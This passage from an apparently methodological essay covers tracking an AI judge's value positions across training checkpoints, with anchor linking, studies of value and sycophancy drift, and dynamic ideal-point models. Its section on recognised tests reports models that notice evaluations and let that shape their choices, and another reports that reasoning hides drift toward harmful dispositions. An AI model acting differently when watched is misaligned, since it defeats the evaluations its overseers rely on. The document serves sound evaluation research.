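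We don't need the human ratings to detect movement, because they are the same at both dates and cancel when we subtract one gap from the other. They do show whether the judge has moved towards or away from human raters, as long as the ratings remain a valid standard.

Average gaps can also hide changes that cancel out, as in the ten-anchor example. In Li's data, the average score for correctness moved by only 0.008 between the two Gemini versions, but the versions gave different scores to 30% of the replies. Some of those differences are noise, and item-by-item analysis is needed to tell whether the rest follow a pattern.

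*Fixed-parameter calibration* can place new items on the old scale. It estimates the new items' parameters while holding those of the old anchors constant, so earlier positions don't change. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ability benchmarks, using results from about 400 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted a model's score on the full dataset to within two or three percentage points.

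Their method needs many reference models. On one collection of benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 and became reliable at around 100. A panel of ten outside judges would probably be too small, although contestable verdicts could require a different number. Fixed-parameter calibration also treats the old estimates as exact, so an early mistake persists. Jewsbury and colleagues avoid this by solving for the link separately in each of 200 posterior draws, so the final estimates include the uncertainty about the link.

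Habba and colleagues found that choosing the anchors with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors than choosing anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty and discrimination. The most discriminating items tended to cluster in one region, so they gave little information about models elsewhere.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of anchor, a fixed opponent that a benchmark compares every model with, and seems at first to recommend the opposite. The study tried 22 opponents and checked the resulting rankings against rankings from all possible pairings. Middling opponents worked best, and the strongest and weakest worked worst. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others.

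Both results follow from the fact that an item is informative only near its cut point. A middling opponent suits a group of models of similar strength, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that the best choice changes when the group does. A lineage's position may change a lot during training, so its anchors need cut points across the whole range it covers. This also affects the choice of bridge judges. P and Q should be far apart, but a judge that approves or rejects nearly everything provides little information about where new items lie.

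Nobody can be sure in advance how a model's values will change across checkpoints. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an anchor only if at least one model on its reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model falls outside the panel's range, the method generates more items near that model's boundary and links them to the existing scale. A laboratory could do the same when a checkpoint starts to approve or reject all the anchors.

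### Leaked anchors and recognised tests

A laboratory that trains the judge on its own logs may include the anchors in the training data. Once a checkpoint has learned a particular verdict on an anchor, that verdict no longer depends on θ. Purification may detect the leaked anchors if there are only a few. But if all of them leak, they may be consistent with one another, and the result will look like a change of position.

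A held-out set can expose such a leak. The laboratory uses the outside judges to calibrate two sets of anchors at the start, then gives only one of them to the lineage. Months later, it gives both to the same checkpoint. If the familiar set puts the checkpoint at 0.9 and the reserve set puts it at 0.4, and noise can't explain the difference, a leak is a likely cause. After this test, the reserve set is no longer fresh.

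Rotation limits exposure by replacing some anchors each period and using the rest to calibrate the new ones. However, errors build up along this chain of calibrations. If each link adds an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error after 16 links is 0.2, as large as many of the movements we might want to detect.

After a training run ends, a laboratory that has stored its checkpoints can write a new set of items and give it to every checkpoint in the run. Schools and courts don't have this option. No checkpoint can have trained on the new items, and no chain of links is necessary. However, this works only in retrospect, and outsiders can't do it once a vendor has withdrawn the old versions.

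A judge can recognise that it is taking a test even when the items are new. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Recognition doesn't harm an anchor if the verdict stays the same, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the changes that recognition causes.

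If later checkpoints recognise the anchors more often and therefore judge them more strictly, all the intercepts may fall together. This is the one pattern that purification can't detect. The best precaution is to take anchors from ordinary traffic and mix them with live cases in the same format. Frozen outside judges can then score both the anchors and a sample of the live cases. If the checkpoint has become stricter than those judges on the anchors but not on similar live cases, its behaviour on the anchors is a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Recognition is only one possible cause, since Zhang and Yang found that anchors can overstate a shift for other reasons.

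## How training has been seen to move models' values

Estimating how a model's values move during training requires an assumption about how far they can move between checkpoints. The right assumption depends on whether values change steadily throughout training, jump at particular moments or settle early. Most studies that measure values at successive points in training have the model write answers, then use a second model to classify the stance of each answer. Only two of the studies below follow a model's own judgements through training.

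### Fast change at the start of fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tracked most closely when values move during training. They fine-tuned two sizes each of the base models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and had every checkpoint write five answers to each of 550 questions, 50 per topic on 11 topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, its judgments matched the researchers' 92% of the time. Averaging the estimates for each topic gives a checkpoint three probabilities per topic, such as the probability of a neutral answer on immigration.

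Two quantities describe how each probability changes over a stage of training:

- *Drift magnitude* is the probability at the end of the stage minus the probability at the start.
- *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps it takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value reached.

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of fine-tuning (a drift time of 0.09). Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The training data explain the difference well, since about 72% of the sampled WildChat examples on related topics were neutral,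 while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

Part of the early jump may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since fine-tuning started from a base model. Drift magnitude and drift time also leave out much of the path. If a probability climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 and then falls back to 0.4, the drift magnitude is 0.1, but the drift time refers to the peak at 0.8. Drift time also can't be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. The drift times for one set of later runs are all multiples of 0.07, which suggests about 14 checkpoints per run. A sudden jump between two checkpoints would look the same as a smooth rise.

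### How much preference training adds

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models further with three preference algorithms. PPO, the one that needs a separate reward model, penalizes straying from the fine-tuned model. DPO also uses the fine-tuned model as a reference. SimPO has no such reference, and largely stops changing the model once the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

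They conclude that standard preference data cause minimal drift, but their own figures for the dataset UltraFeedback are less uniform. These are the changes in the probability of a supporting answer:

| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The largest of these is about 70% of the size of the WildChat shift, which is hard to call minimal. On abortion, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.07 and of opposition by 0.06, and lowered the probability of neutrality by 0.13. The model took sides more often, but its average stance hardly moved, so neither the DPO column nor a single position would show the change.

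Bhatia and colleagues suspected that standard preference data move values so little because the chosen and rejected responses usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting responses as chosen in one condition and the opposing responses as chosen in the other. On immigration, PPO moved the probability of support by only 0.00 and −0.02 in the two conditions. When the chosen responses were supportive, SimPO raised it by 0.15, with a drift time of 0.34, and DPO raised it by 0.53. When the chosen responses were opposed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. The paper reports this shift as 0.46 in the probability of support, probably a slip for opposition. PPO moved the model further when the researchers weakened the penalty for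 departing from the starting model. How far preference training moves a model therefore depends on both the contrast in the data and the algorithm.

In the open model OLMo 3, ordinary preference data moved some values in the opposite direction from earlier training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels compared the values that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct expressed across its post-training. Safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO. Sun and colleagues could predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone by comparing the model's internal activations on the preference data with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

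They also found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often, although many values seemed to shift. The prediction method may have detected little else. In a scaling model, this would be movement along one dimension, even though it looks like many changes when the values are listed separately.

The study ranks values by having a grader model score how strongly an answer expresses each of two values, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of these pairwise comparisons into a single order. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026) tested such rankings on finished models. The rankings predicted new comparisons with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini (guessing would give 50%). A small change in the ranking would therefore mean little for a model like o4-mini.

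### What a second round of training can undo

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varies the mix of opinions in the training data instead of following one run through time. The experiment uses US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. The researchers built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. The models chose from fixed options, so their answers needed no interpretation.

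The *agreement score* measures the share of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, counting only answers that match either group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match both groups equally often. On questions that the training data covered in different wording, every path exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For example, when 70% of the examples came from one group, the model's answers matched that group more than 70% of the time. On questions the training data didn't cover, the score followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and then levelled off. Training cases that merely resemble some of the anchors could therefore distort the link between checkpoints, much as leaked anchors do.

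The researchers next tried to undo a preference, starting from 11 checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture returned all of them to 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and it moved extreme checkpoints back only when a clear majority of the examples opposed their preference. Some checkpoints on training paths that included GRPO did not return to 0.5 under any mixture.

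Supervised fine-tuning can replace a position, while DPO and GRPO tend to preserve the one they inherit. Two checkpoints with similar positions can also differ in how stable those positions are, depending on their training history. An agreement score doesn't measure this difference. Among models that sided with Republicans after two stages, those that had done so since the first stage changed 2% of their answers under an intervention called Override, while those that had started out neutral changed 10%.

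### Two kinds of judge followed through training

The closest published case to an AI judge tracked through its own training is a pair of reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of *agency* words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma.

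To see how this difference develops, Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with the same settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 9,578. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and stayed stable after about a third of the training. Both models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based model coming to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model coming to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

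The gap never closed in that run. In other runs, about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Two public reward models trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models, with gaps that are largest at the start and then narrow without disappearing.

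These results suggest that a reward model's standards still reflect its starting model long after training has levelled off. They are less informative about sudden movement, because the first checkpoint comes a tenth of the way through training. The curves over time also come from a single question with one-word answers, whereas reward models usually score long replies.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, cover much more of training, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. Each trial briefly describes an action, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same one.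 The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

*Capitulation* is the probability that the verdict flips after the user disagrees, minus the probability that it flips after the neutral remark. It measures how firmly a judge holds to a verdict, not how strict the judge is. Averaged over 240 accounts, it followed very different paths:

- In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developers introduced instruction-like data.
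- In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning.
- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the first available checkpoint and had no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.

In the OLMo jump, the model gave in more often under pressure, with flips after disagreement rising from about 70% to 91%. It also became more consistent when nobody pushed it, with flips after the neutral remark falling from 46% to about 32%. The jump appears when plain speaker labels mark the turns of the conversation. The researchers could not confirm it with the official chat format because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in that format.

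### Similar averages, different items

Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly disagreement affected the verdict on each account, a pattern they call an *item map*. To measure how much of the map carries over from one checkpoint to another, they predicted the later map from how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. They then added the earlier map to the prediction and calculated how much of the remaining error it removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

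| Part of training | Typical carry-over between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Mid-training of K2-Horizon | 0.43 and 0.60 in two model sizes |
| Post-training of OLMo and Tülu-3 | 0.65 to 0.99 |

A comparison of 85 OLMo-3 7B checkpoints found a particularly sharp break at the end of mid-training. Carry-over, or how well one checkpoint's map predicts a later one's, was 0.68 between steps 40,000 and 45,000 and 0.90 between step 45,000 and the end of the stage. It was only 0.09 between the end of the stage and the first checkpoint of the next. Average capitulation shows little sign of this break. It was 0.54 when pretraining ended and 0.59 early in mid-training.

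In an ideal-point model, a break like this would appear as a change in item parameters, so anchors that worked well within one stage could fail at the start of the next. But the result concerns the effect of pressure, and ordinary verdicts on the same accounts may carry over better. Pretraining checkpoints are also usually separated by more training than post-training ones, which probably explains some of the difference in the table.

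A finished model's pattern forms mostly during its own post-training. On the two OLMo-3 7B routes, the supervised fine-tuning checkpoints predicted the final map with values of 0.53 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints with 0.92 and 0.91. Models that share a base but follow different routes can react very differently to the same account. Hermes-3 and Meta's own instruction-tuned model both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but when the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the probability of a flip rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model. A shared base is therefore weak evidence that items will work the same way in two models.

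Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) uses 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different *constitution*, a list of statements describing a trait such as humour, sarcasm or goodness. The models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers against all 11 constitutions. The results are Elo scores, which are logarithmic, so a gain of 156 points multiplies a model's underlying score by about 2.5.

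Training on a trait raised the score for that trait by 156 points on average. But the model trained on sarcasm gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Training on goodness raised the goodness score by only 15 points, and every other kind of training lowered it, including training to be loving. Instructing the original model to be sarcastic did not produce the link between sarcasm and misalignment. A prompted model is therefore a poor substitute for a trained checkpoint in this kind of test.

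The researchers also tested intermediate checkpoints of the loving model. This model was trained in an unusual order, first with DPO and then with supervised fine-tuning on its own reflections. Much of the gain on the loving constitution came early in DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints matched or beat the last DPO checkpoint. Scores on other traits kept changing, and the goodness score fell during DPO. If the researchers had tested only the intended trait, they might have concluded too early that the model's character had largely settled.

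### The apparent shape depends on how the model answers

The same training can appear to change a model gradually or suddenly, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The models then answered questions on topics such as gaining resources or accepting shutdown, and AI scorers rated the answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When the same checkpoints answered with reasoning off, their behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew, as did readings of their internal states.

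A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, although Kaplan is less certain of this estimate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* also found that reasoning weakened the effect of training, but its models' preferences still changed roughly linearly with the mixture of opinions. Reasoning therefore doesn't always turn gradual change into a threshold. Both experiments vary the training data across separate runs, so they can't show when a change would appear within one run. If an AI judge writes a critique before its verdict, testing each checkpoint with and without the critique would still be worthwhile.

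Using a second model to read the answers, a step that a judge's own verdicts don't need, is another possible source of error. GPT-4o agreed with Bhatia and her colleagues in 92 of 100 cases, so its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 85% and 96%. If its mistakes stay the same throughout training, much of their effect cancels when the researchers compare two checkpoints. But fine-tuning also changes the length and tone of a model's answers, and GPT-4o might read a tidy, cautious answer as more neutral than a rambling one with the same content.

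Topic averages, like average scores on anchors, can hide changes in opposite directions. Kaplan saw something similar in a preliminary test of seven traits, in which the overall score stayed still while two traits moved clearly. Bhatia and colleagues report averages over 50 questions per topic, which could hide such movement too.

### Which stage matters most

The studies place the main change at different points:

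| | What the model does | How its stance is read | Where the main change comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Writes answers | GPT-4o classifies them | Early in supervised fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues | Writes answers | A model grades them | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in opposite directions |
| *Side Effects of Character Training* | Writes answers and judges others | The models judge one another | Early in DPO, for the loving model |
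| Christian and colleagues | Scores words | Directly from the scores | First third of reward-model training |
| Huang and Cai, average capitulation | Gives verdicts | Directly from verdict probabilities | Often before post-training |
| Huang and Cai, item map | Gives verdicts | Directly from verdict probabilities | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |

Studies agree fairly well that much of the movement comes soon after a new kind of training begins. Bhatia and colleagues saw this in fine-tuning, and the loving model gained early in DPO. OLMo-3's capitulation jumped when its training data changed, although mid-training isn't usually counted as a new stage of alignment. The reward models moved more gradually, but still mostly in the first third of training. A tracker that saves checkpoints at equal intervals will therefore tend to have too few from soon after a change in training, when they are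 most useful.

The disagreement over supervised fine-tuning and DPO is partly about what counts as a value. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on political and social topics, and ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast such stances. Sun and colleagues measured values that depend heavily on refusal, and a preference dataset can change how often a model refuses even if none of its pairs favor a position on immigration. An AI judge that screens replies for safety may resemble the OLMo case more closely, because its verdicts also depend on its risk threshold.

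Reinforcement learning after DPO usually left Huang and Cai's item maps almost unchanged, but OLMo-2 32B acquired most of its final map during reinforcement learning. A laboratory therefore has reason to keep checking its judge after DPO.

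## Statistical models of a moving position

Values tend to move most just after a change in training, so a statistical model of a lineage should allow for an occasional large move without treating ordinary noise as one. Whether it can depends mostly on its assumption about how far a judge's position moves from one checkpoint to the next.

### From a fixed position to a random walk

The strictest assumption is that the position never changes. The verdicts from all checkpoints can then be pooled into one precise estimate, but the assumption rules out drift in advance. The loosest assumption is that the position at each checkpoint is unrelated to the one before. This allows any movement, but each estimate is less precise because it uses only one checkpoint's verdicts.

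Researchers who study Congress use both fixed and changing positions for its members. Voteview's *Data* (2021), the guide to a public database of scores for every member, describes a NOMINATE score, which assumes one position for a whole career, and a Nokken-Poole score, which treats each Congress as completely separate.

Martin and Quinn chose a compromise for the Supreme Court, a *random walk*:

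θ(t) is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ(t − 1) and variance Δ.

The best guess for this term's position is last term's position, and the evolution variance Δ sets how far off that guess is likely to be. If Δ is 0, the position can't move, as in the constant model. The separate model corresponds to a very large Δ, where last term's position doesn't help estimate this term's. For values in between, each term's estimate also uses information from neighbouring terms.

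The square root of Δ is the size of a typical step, about 0.32 when Δ is 0.1 and 0.03 when Δ is 0.001. The steps are independent, so their variances add. Under the prior, the typical net movement over 20 steps is therefore about 1.4 when Δ is 0.1 and 0.14 when Δ is 0.001.

### Forwards, then backwards

Martin and Quinn's algorithm repeats the three-step cycle of the static Bayesian model, drawing the latent utilities, then the item parameters, then the positions. Only the third step differs, because each justice now has a position for each term and the algorithm draws the whole series at once. Given the utilities and item parameters, subtracting α from a utility leaves βθ + ε, a noisy measurement of θ.

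The algorithm then goes through the justice's career in order, a step called *forward filtering*. In each term, it forecasts the position from the earlier terms and corrects the forecast using that term's measurements. The next step is *backward sampling*, in which the algorithm draws a position for the last term and works back to the start, drawing each earlier position based on the one it has just drawn for the following term. Martin and Quinn draw the series in one block because neighbouring positions are highly correlated, so updating them one by one would explore the possibilities very slowly.

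The two passes give *filtered* and *smoothed* estimates. *StanBKT* (2026), which describes software for tracking what students have mastered, explains that filtered estimates use the answers so far, while smoothed estimates use later answers as well. A laboratory deciding whether to stop a training run has only filtered estimates of the latest checkpoint, but someone studying a finished run can use smoothed ones.

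### What the model found on the Supreme Court

Martin and Quinn applied the model to 29 justices over the 47 terms from 1953 to 1999. The data covered 3,450 non-unanimous cases, between 40 and 104 per term. They set Δ to 0.1 for every justice except William Douglas, for whom they used 0.001 because he was ideologically extreme and heard few cases late in his career. The prior on a justice's starting position had a variance of 0.1 for nine justices, to hold them near chosen values, and 1 for the others.

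Harry Blackmun moved the most strikingly. The probability that he stood further right in 1980 than in his first term was 0.00 to two decimal places. The probability that Potter Stewart stood further right in 1979 than in 1958 was 0.14, which Martin and Quinn don't count as a significant change. John Marshall Harlan was almost certainly further right in 1964 than in 1954. The probability that he was still further right in 1970 than in 1954 was only 0.55, so a comparison of his first and last terms would have missed the movement.

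In 1998, Epstein, Hoekstra and colleagues tracked each justice's share of liberal votes, correcting for changes in the caseload. They found trends for Earl Warren, Tom Clark and Lewis Powell but none for Thurgood Marshall or William Brennan. Martin and Quinn, using their random-walk model, found trends for Marshall and Brennan but not for the other three. The model also gave more precise positions than separate estimates for each term in almost every instance.

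Martin and Quinn refitted the model with other values of Δ. Several justices still showed significant trends when Δ was 0.01, but near 0.001 most of the series became fairly flat. They had used 0.001 for Douglas from the outset, so a flat line for him would be weak evidence that he hadn't moved.

### A jump seen through the filter

A court's membership and caseload change gradually, but a training run can switch algorithms between one checkpoint and the next. Suppose the estimate of each checkpoint's position from its verdicts alone has a variance V of 0.008, about what 140 items as informative as the lock-pick item would give. The judge's position stays at 0 for a long time, then jumps to 1 at the start of a new stage and remains there.

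The filter arrives at the new checkpoint with an estimate m, which has variance C. Since the judge may have moved, the variance of the forecast is R = C + Δ. If the new verdicts alone point to position y, the corrected estimate is

m + A(y − m), where A = R/(R + V).

A is the *gain*, the share of the surprise that the filter accepts. The corrected estimate has variance AV. After enough checkpoints this variance stops changing, so C = AV. Substituting R = C + Δ into the formula for A gives C² + ΔC − ΔV = 0, and solving it gives

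A = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, where q = Δ/V.

A depends only on q, the ratio of Δ to the measurement variance. When Δ is 0.001, q is 0.125 and A is 0.30, so the filter shows 0.30 of the jump on average at the first checkpoint after it. Each later checkpoint closes the same share of the remaining gap, so after n checkpoints the filter shows 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ of the jump on average.

| | Δ = 0.001 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 |
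|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered position, first checkpoint after the jump | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Second checkpoint | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Third checkpoint | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed position, last checkpoint before the jump | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Typical filtering error if the judge never moves | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With Δ at 0.001, a sudden change looks like a gradual one. But the last row shows that when the judge's position doesn't change, this small value removes more than half of the noise in the raw measurements, which have a typical error of 0.09. With Δ at 0.1, there is almost no smoothing, and the filtered series is hardly better than the raw one.

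The error bars don't show how far off the estimate is after the jump. At the first checkpoint after it, the filter with Δ at 0.001 gives a position of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, although the judge is at 1. The formula for the variance contains Δ and V but not the verdicts, so a surprising result doesn't widen the interval. Plotting the forecast errors alongside the positions would expose the jump at once, because the error at this checkpoint is 1, while its expected size, the square root of R + V, is about 0.11.

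Smoothing reduces the delay but also spreads the jump to earlier checkpoints. In this example, the smoothed position is m + (1 − A)(s − m), where s is the smoothed position of the next checkpoint. For the first checkpoint after the jump, smoothing raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.59. The checkpoint before it has a filtered position of 0 but a smoothed position of 0.70 × 0.59, or 0.41, and the one before that has a smoothed position of 0.29. On a graph, the judge seems to start moving well before the new stage begins, so a laboratory looking for the cause would search the wrong training data.

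A normal distribution for the steps between periods penalises the square of each step. One step of 1 has a penalty proportional to 1, while five steps of 0.2 have a total penalty proportional to 0.2. The model therefore estimates a sudden change as a gradual one unless the measurements are precise enough to outweigh the penalty. Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models*, describe a general tradeoff between models that treat each period separately, which waste information, and models that smooth over time, which are biased when the trait changes rapidly.

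### Lines, breaks and smooth curves

The dynamic versions of NOMINATE make a stronger assumption than the random walk. According to Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* (2004), D-NOMINATE assumes that a legislator's position moves along a straight line from one Congress to the next, and DW-NOMINATE is very similar. Poole and Rosenthal tried more flexible curves, but these barely improved the fit. A legislator must have served in at least three Congresses for the model to fit a line. The guide advises against comparing scores across periods with different party systems.

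The political scientists Bateman and Lapinski say the assumption of linear change is one of those that have kept historians of American politics from using the scores for some of their questions. The assumption would also be a poor choice for a lineage. If a judge stays at 0 for ten checkpoints and at 1 for the next ten, the best-fitting line runs from −0.21 to 1.21. The line shows movement in all 19 intervals between checkpoints, although the judge moved in only one.

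*Change-point models* assume that a position stays constant for a while and then jumps. With ten checkpoints on each side of a jump, averaging the positions on each side gives an estimate of the jump with a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 when using only the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

Such models can find a break that was not specified in advance. *Change-Point Estimation in High-Dimensional Markov Random Field Models* (2014) fits one to 7,949 contested votes in the US Senate and dates the main break to 17 January 1995, two weeks after a new Republican majority took over. It models which seats vote together rather than ideal points, so the result supports the search method more than it shows that any senator moved. The paper describes its assumption that nothing changes on either side of the break as a working model.

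A lineage of checkpoints probably needs a less rigid model, because the reward models that Christian and colleagues followed moved gradually for a third of their training. A model that assumes flat stretches may represent gradual movement as a series of breaks. In simulations, the model in *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025) detected nearly all the transition points, whether the change was sharp or gradual. But it sorts members of the House into groups, so it would need adapting to follow one judge along a scale.

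Another model keeps the random walk but changes the distribution of its steps. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as Student's t, makes most steps small without making large ones practically impossible. With Δ at 0.001, a step of 1 or more has a probability below 1 in 10²⁰⁰ under the normal distribution, but about 6 in a million under a t distribution with the same scale and four degrees of freedom. Such a step is still rare, but the verdicts can provide enough evidence to infer one. If the previous position is known to be 0 and the new verdicts point to 1, the most probable new position is about 0.96.

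In simulations by Reuning and colleagues, their robust dynamic model did better than the alternatives when the trait changed rapidly, and as well as the ordinary dynamic model when it didn't. Applied to the Supreme Court, it detected shocks in voting patterns that the ordinary model had missed. Its weakness with AI judges would be that a single bad measurement, such as a checkpoint run with the wrong prompt, could appear as a large step away followed by a large step back. A jump therefore needs at least one more checkpoint to confirm it.

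*Gaussian-process models* drop the steps altogether and specify how strongly the positions at any two times are correlated. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, use the formula

correlation = (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ),

where d is the time between the two positions and ℓ is the *length scale*. For Senate votes on abortion they set ℓ to six Congresses. By this formula, a senator's positions in neighbouring Congresses have a correlation of 0.98, positions six Congresses apart 0.52, and positions twelve apart 0.14.

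Chen and colleagues object that a random walk's prior variance keeps growing, which can make justices look too extreme late in their careers. With Martin and Quinn's usual settings, the variance grows from 1 to 4 over 30 terms, whereas a stationary Gaussian process has the same variance at all times. They also object that a random walk makes it hard to use later observations when estimating an earlier position, but Martin and Quinn's method does this with a backward pass.

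Their model classified 93.0% of the abortion votes correctly, compared with 82.5% for a random-walk model. The difference was much smaller on a monthly survey about the economy, at 60.0% compared with 59.3%. The new model also allows item curves of almost any shape, so these gains don't all come from its treatment of time.

*Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026) gives each individual a separate length scale. On a panel of AI judges, this would let a lineage move while a slowly changing commercial model stayed nearly still. But Chen and colleagues' curves are smooth by construction, so they would blur a jump between stages, much as a random walk with a small Δ would.

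### Stage boundaries, uneven gaps and branches

A laboratory usually knows when it changed the training algorithm or the data, whereas political scientists rarely have such a precise date for a possible break. The simplest model for a known boundary is a random walk with a small Δ within each stage and a large one at the boundary. With 0.001 inside the stages and 1 at the boundary, the filtered estimate in the example captures 0.99 of the jump at the first checkpoint, and the smoothed position of the previous checkpoint rises by only 0.002. If the new stage does not move the judge, the large Δ does little harm, because it only makes the estimate at that one checkpoint rely on that checkpoint's own verdicts.

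Heavy-tailed steps suit unrecorded changes, such as an accidental shift in the training data mix halfway through a stage. A single model can use a wide normal step at each known boundary and heavy-tailed steps elsewhere.

Checkpoints are often unevenly spaced, and giving every gap the same Δ would smooth the long gaps too much and the short ones too little. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013) had this problem in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, with 1,983 students in Mississippi who took reading tests at irregular intervals. They made the variance of each step proportional to the time since the previous test day. The OLMo-3-7B-Think checkpoints are 25 training steps apart at first and over 300 apart later. By the same rule, if Δ is 0.001 for a gap of 25 steps, it should be 0.012 for a gap of 300.

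That rule assumes that a thousand steps late in a stage can move a judge as far as a thousand early ones, which the studies of training mostly contradict. A laboratory could use a larger variance per step for the first tenth of a stage, or measure time by the sum of the learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.

Wang and colleagues also include a random effect for each day, because a student who is ill does worse on that day's tests without having become a worse reader. Similarly, a checkpoint can have a quirk that is gone by the next one. Uneven gaps between measurements help to separate lasting movement from passing quirks, because only the variance of lasting movement grows with the length of the gap. Wang and colleagues warn of a substantial risk of confusing the two when the tests are equally spaced.

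Their model also includes an expected upward trend, since children generally get better at reading. Building a similar trend into a model of an AI judge, such as growing strictness during safety training, would be unwise when the purpose is to find out whether such a trend occurs.

When a run branches, such as when a DPO run and a GRPO run start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, the first position on each branch is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the shared checkpoint's position. Treating the branches as two separate lineages would count the shared checkpoint's verdicts twice and could give the same weights two different positions.

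The backward pass then carries information from both branches to the ancestor. When both branches jump in the same direction, they distort the ancestor's estimated position more than one branch would. With Δ at 0.001 and one checkpoint on each branch, two jumps of 1 would move the ancestor's smoothed position by 0.35, compared with 0.21 for a single branch. A large Δ at the fork prevents this, as it does at any other stage boundary.

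### Who decides how far a judge can move

The same verdicts show a sudden jump or a slow drift depending on a number the analyst chose beforehand. A sceptic can therefore argue, with good reason, that the graph may reflect that choice more than the judge's position.
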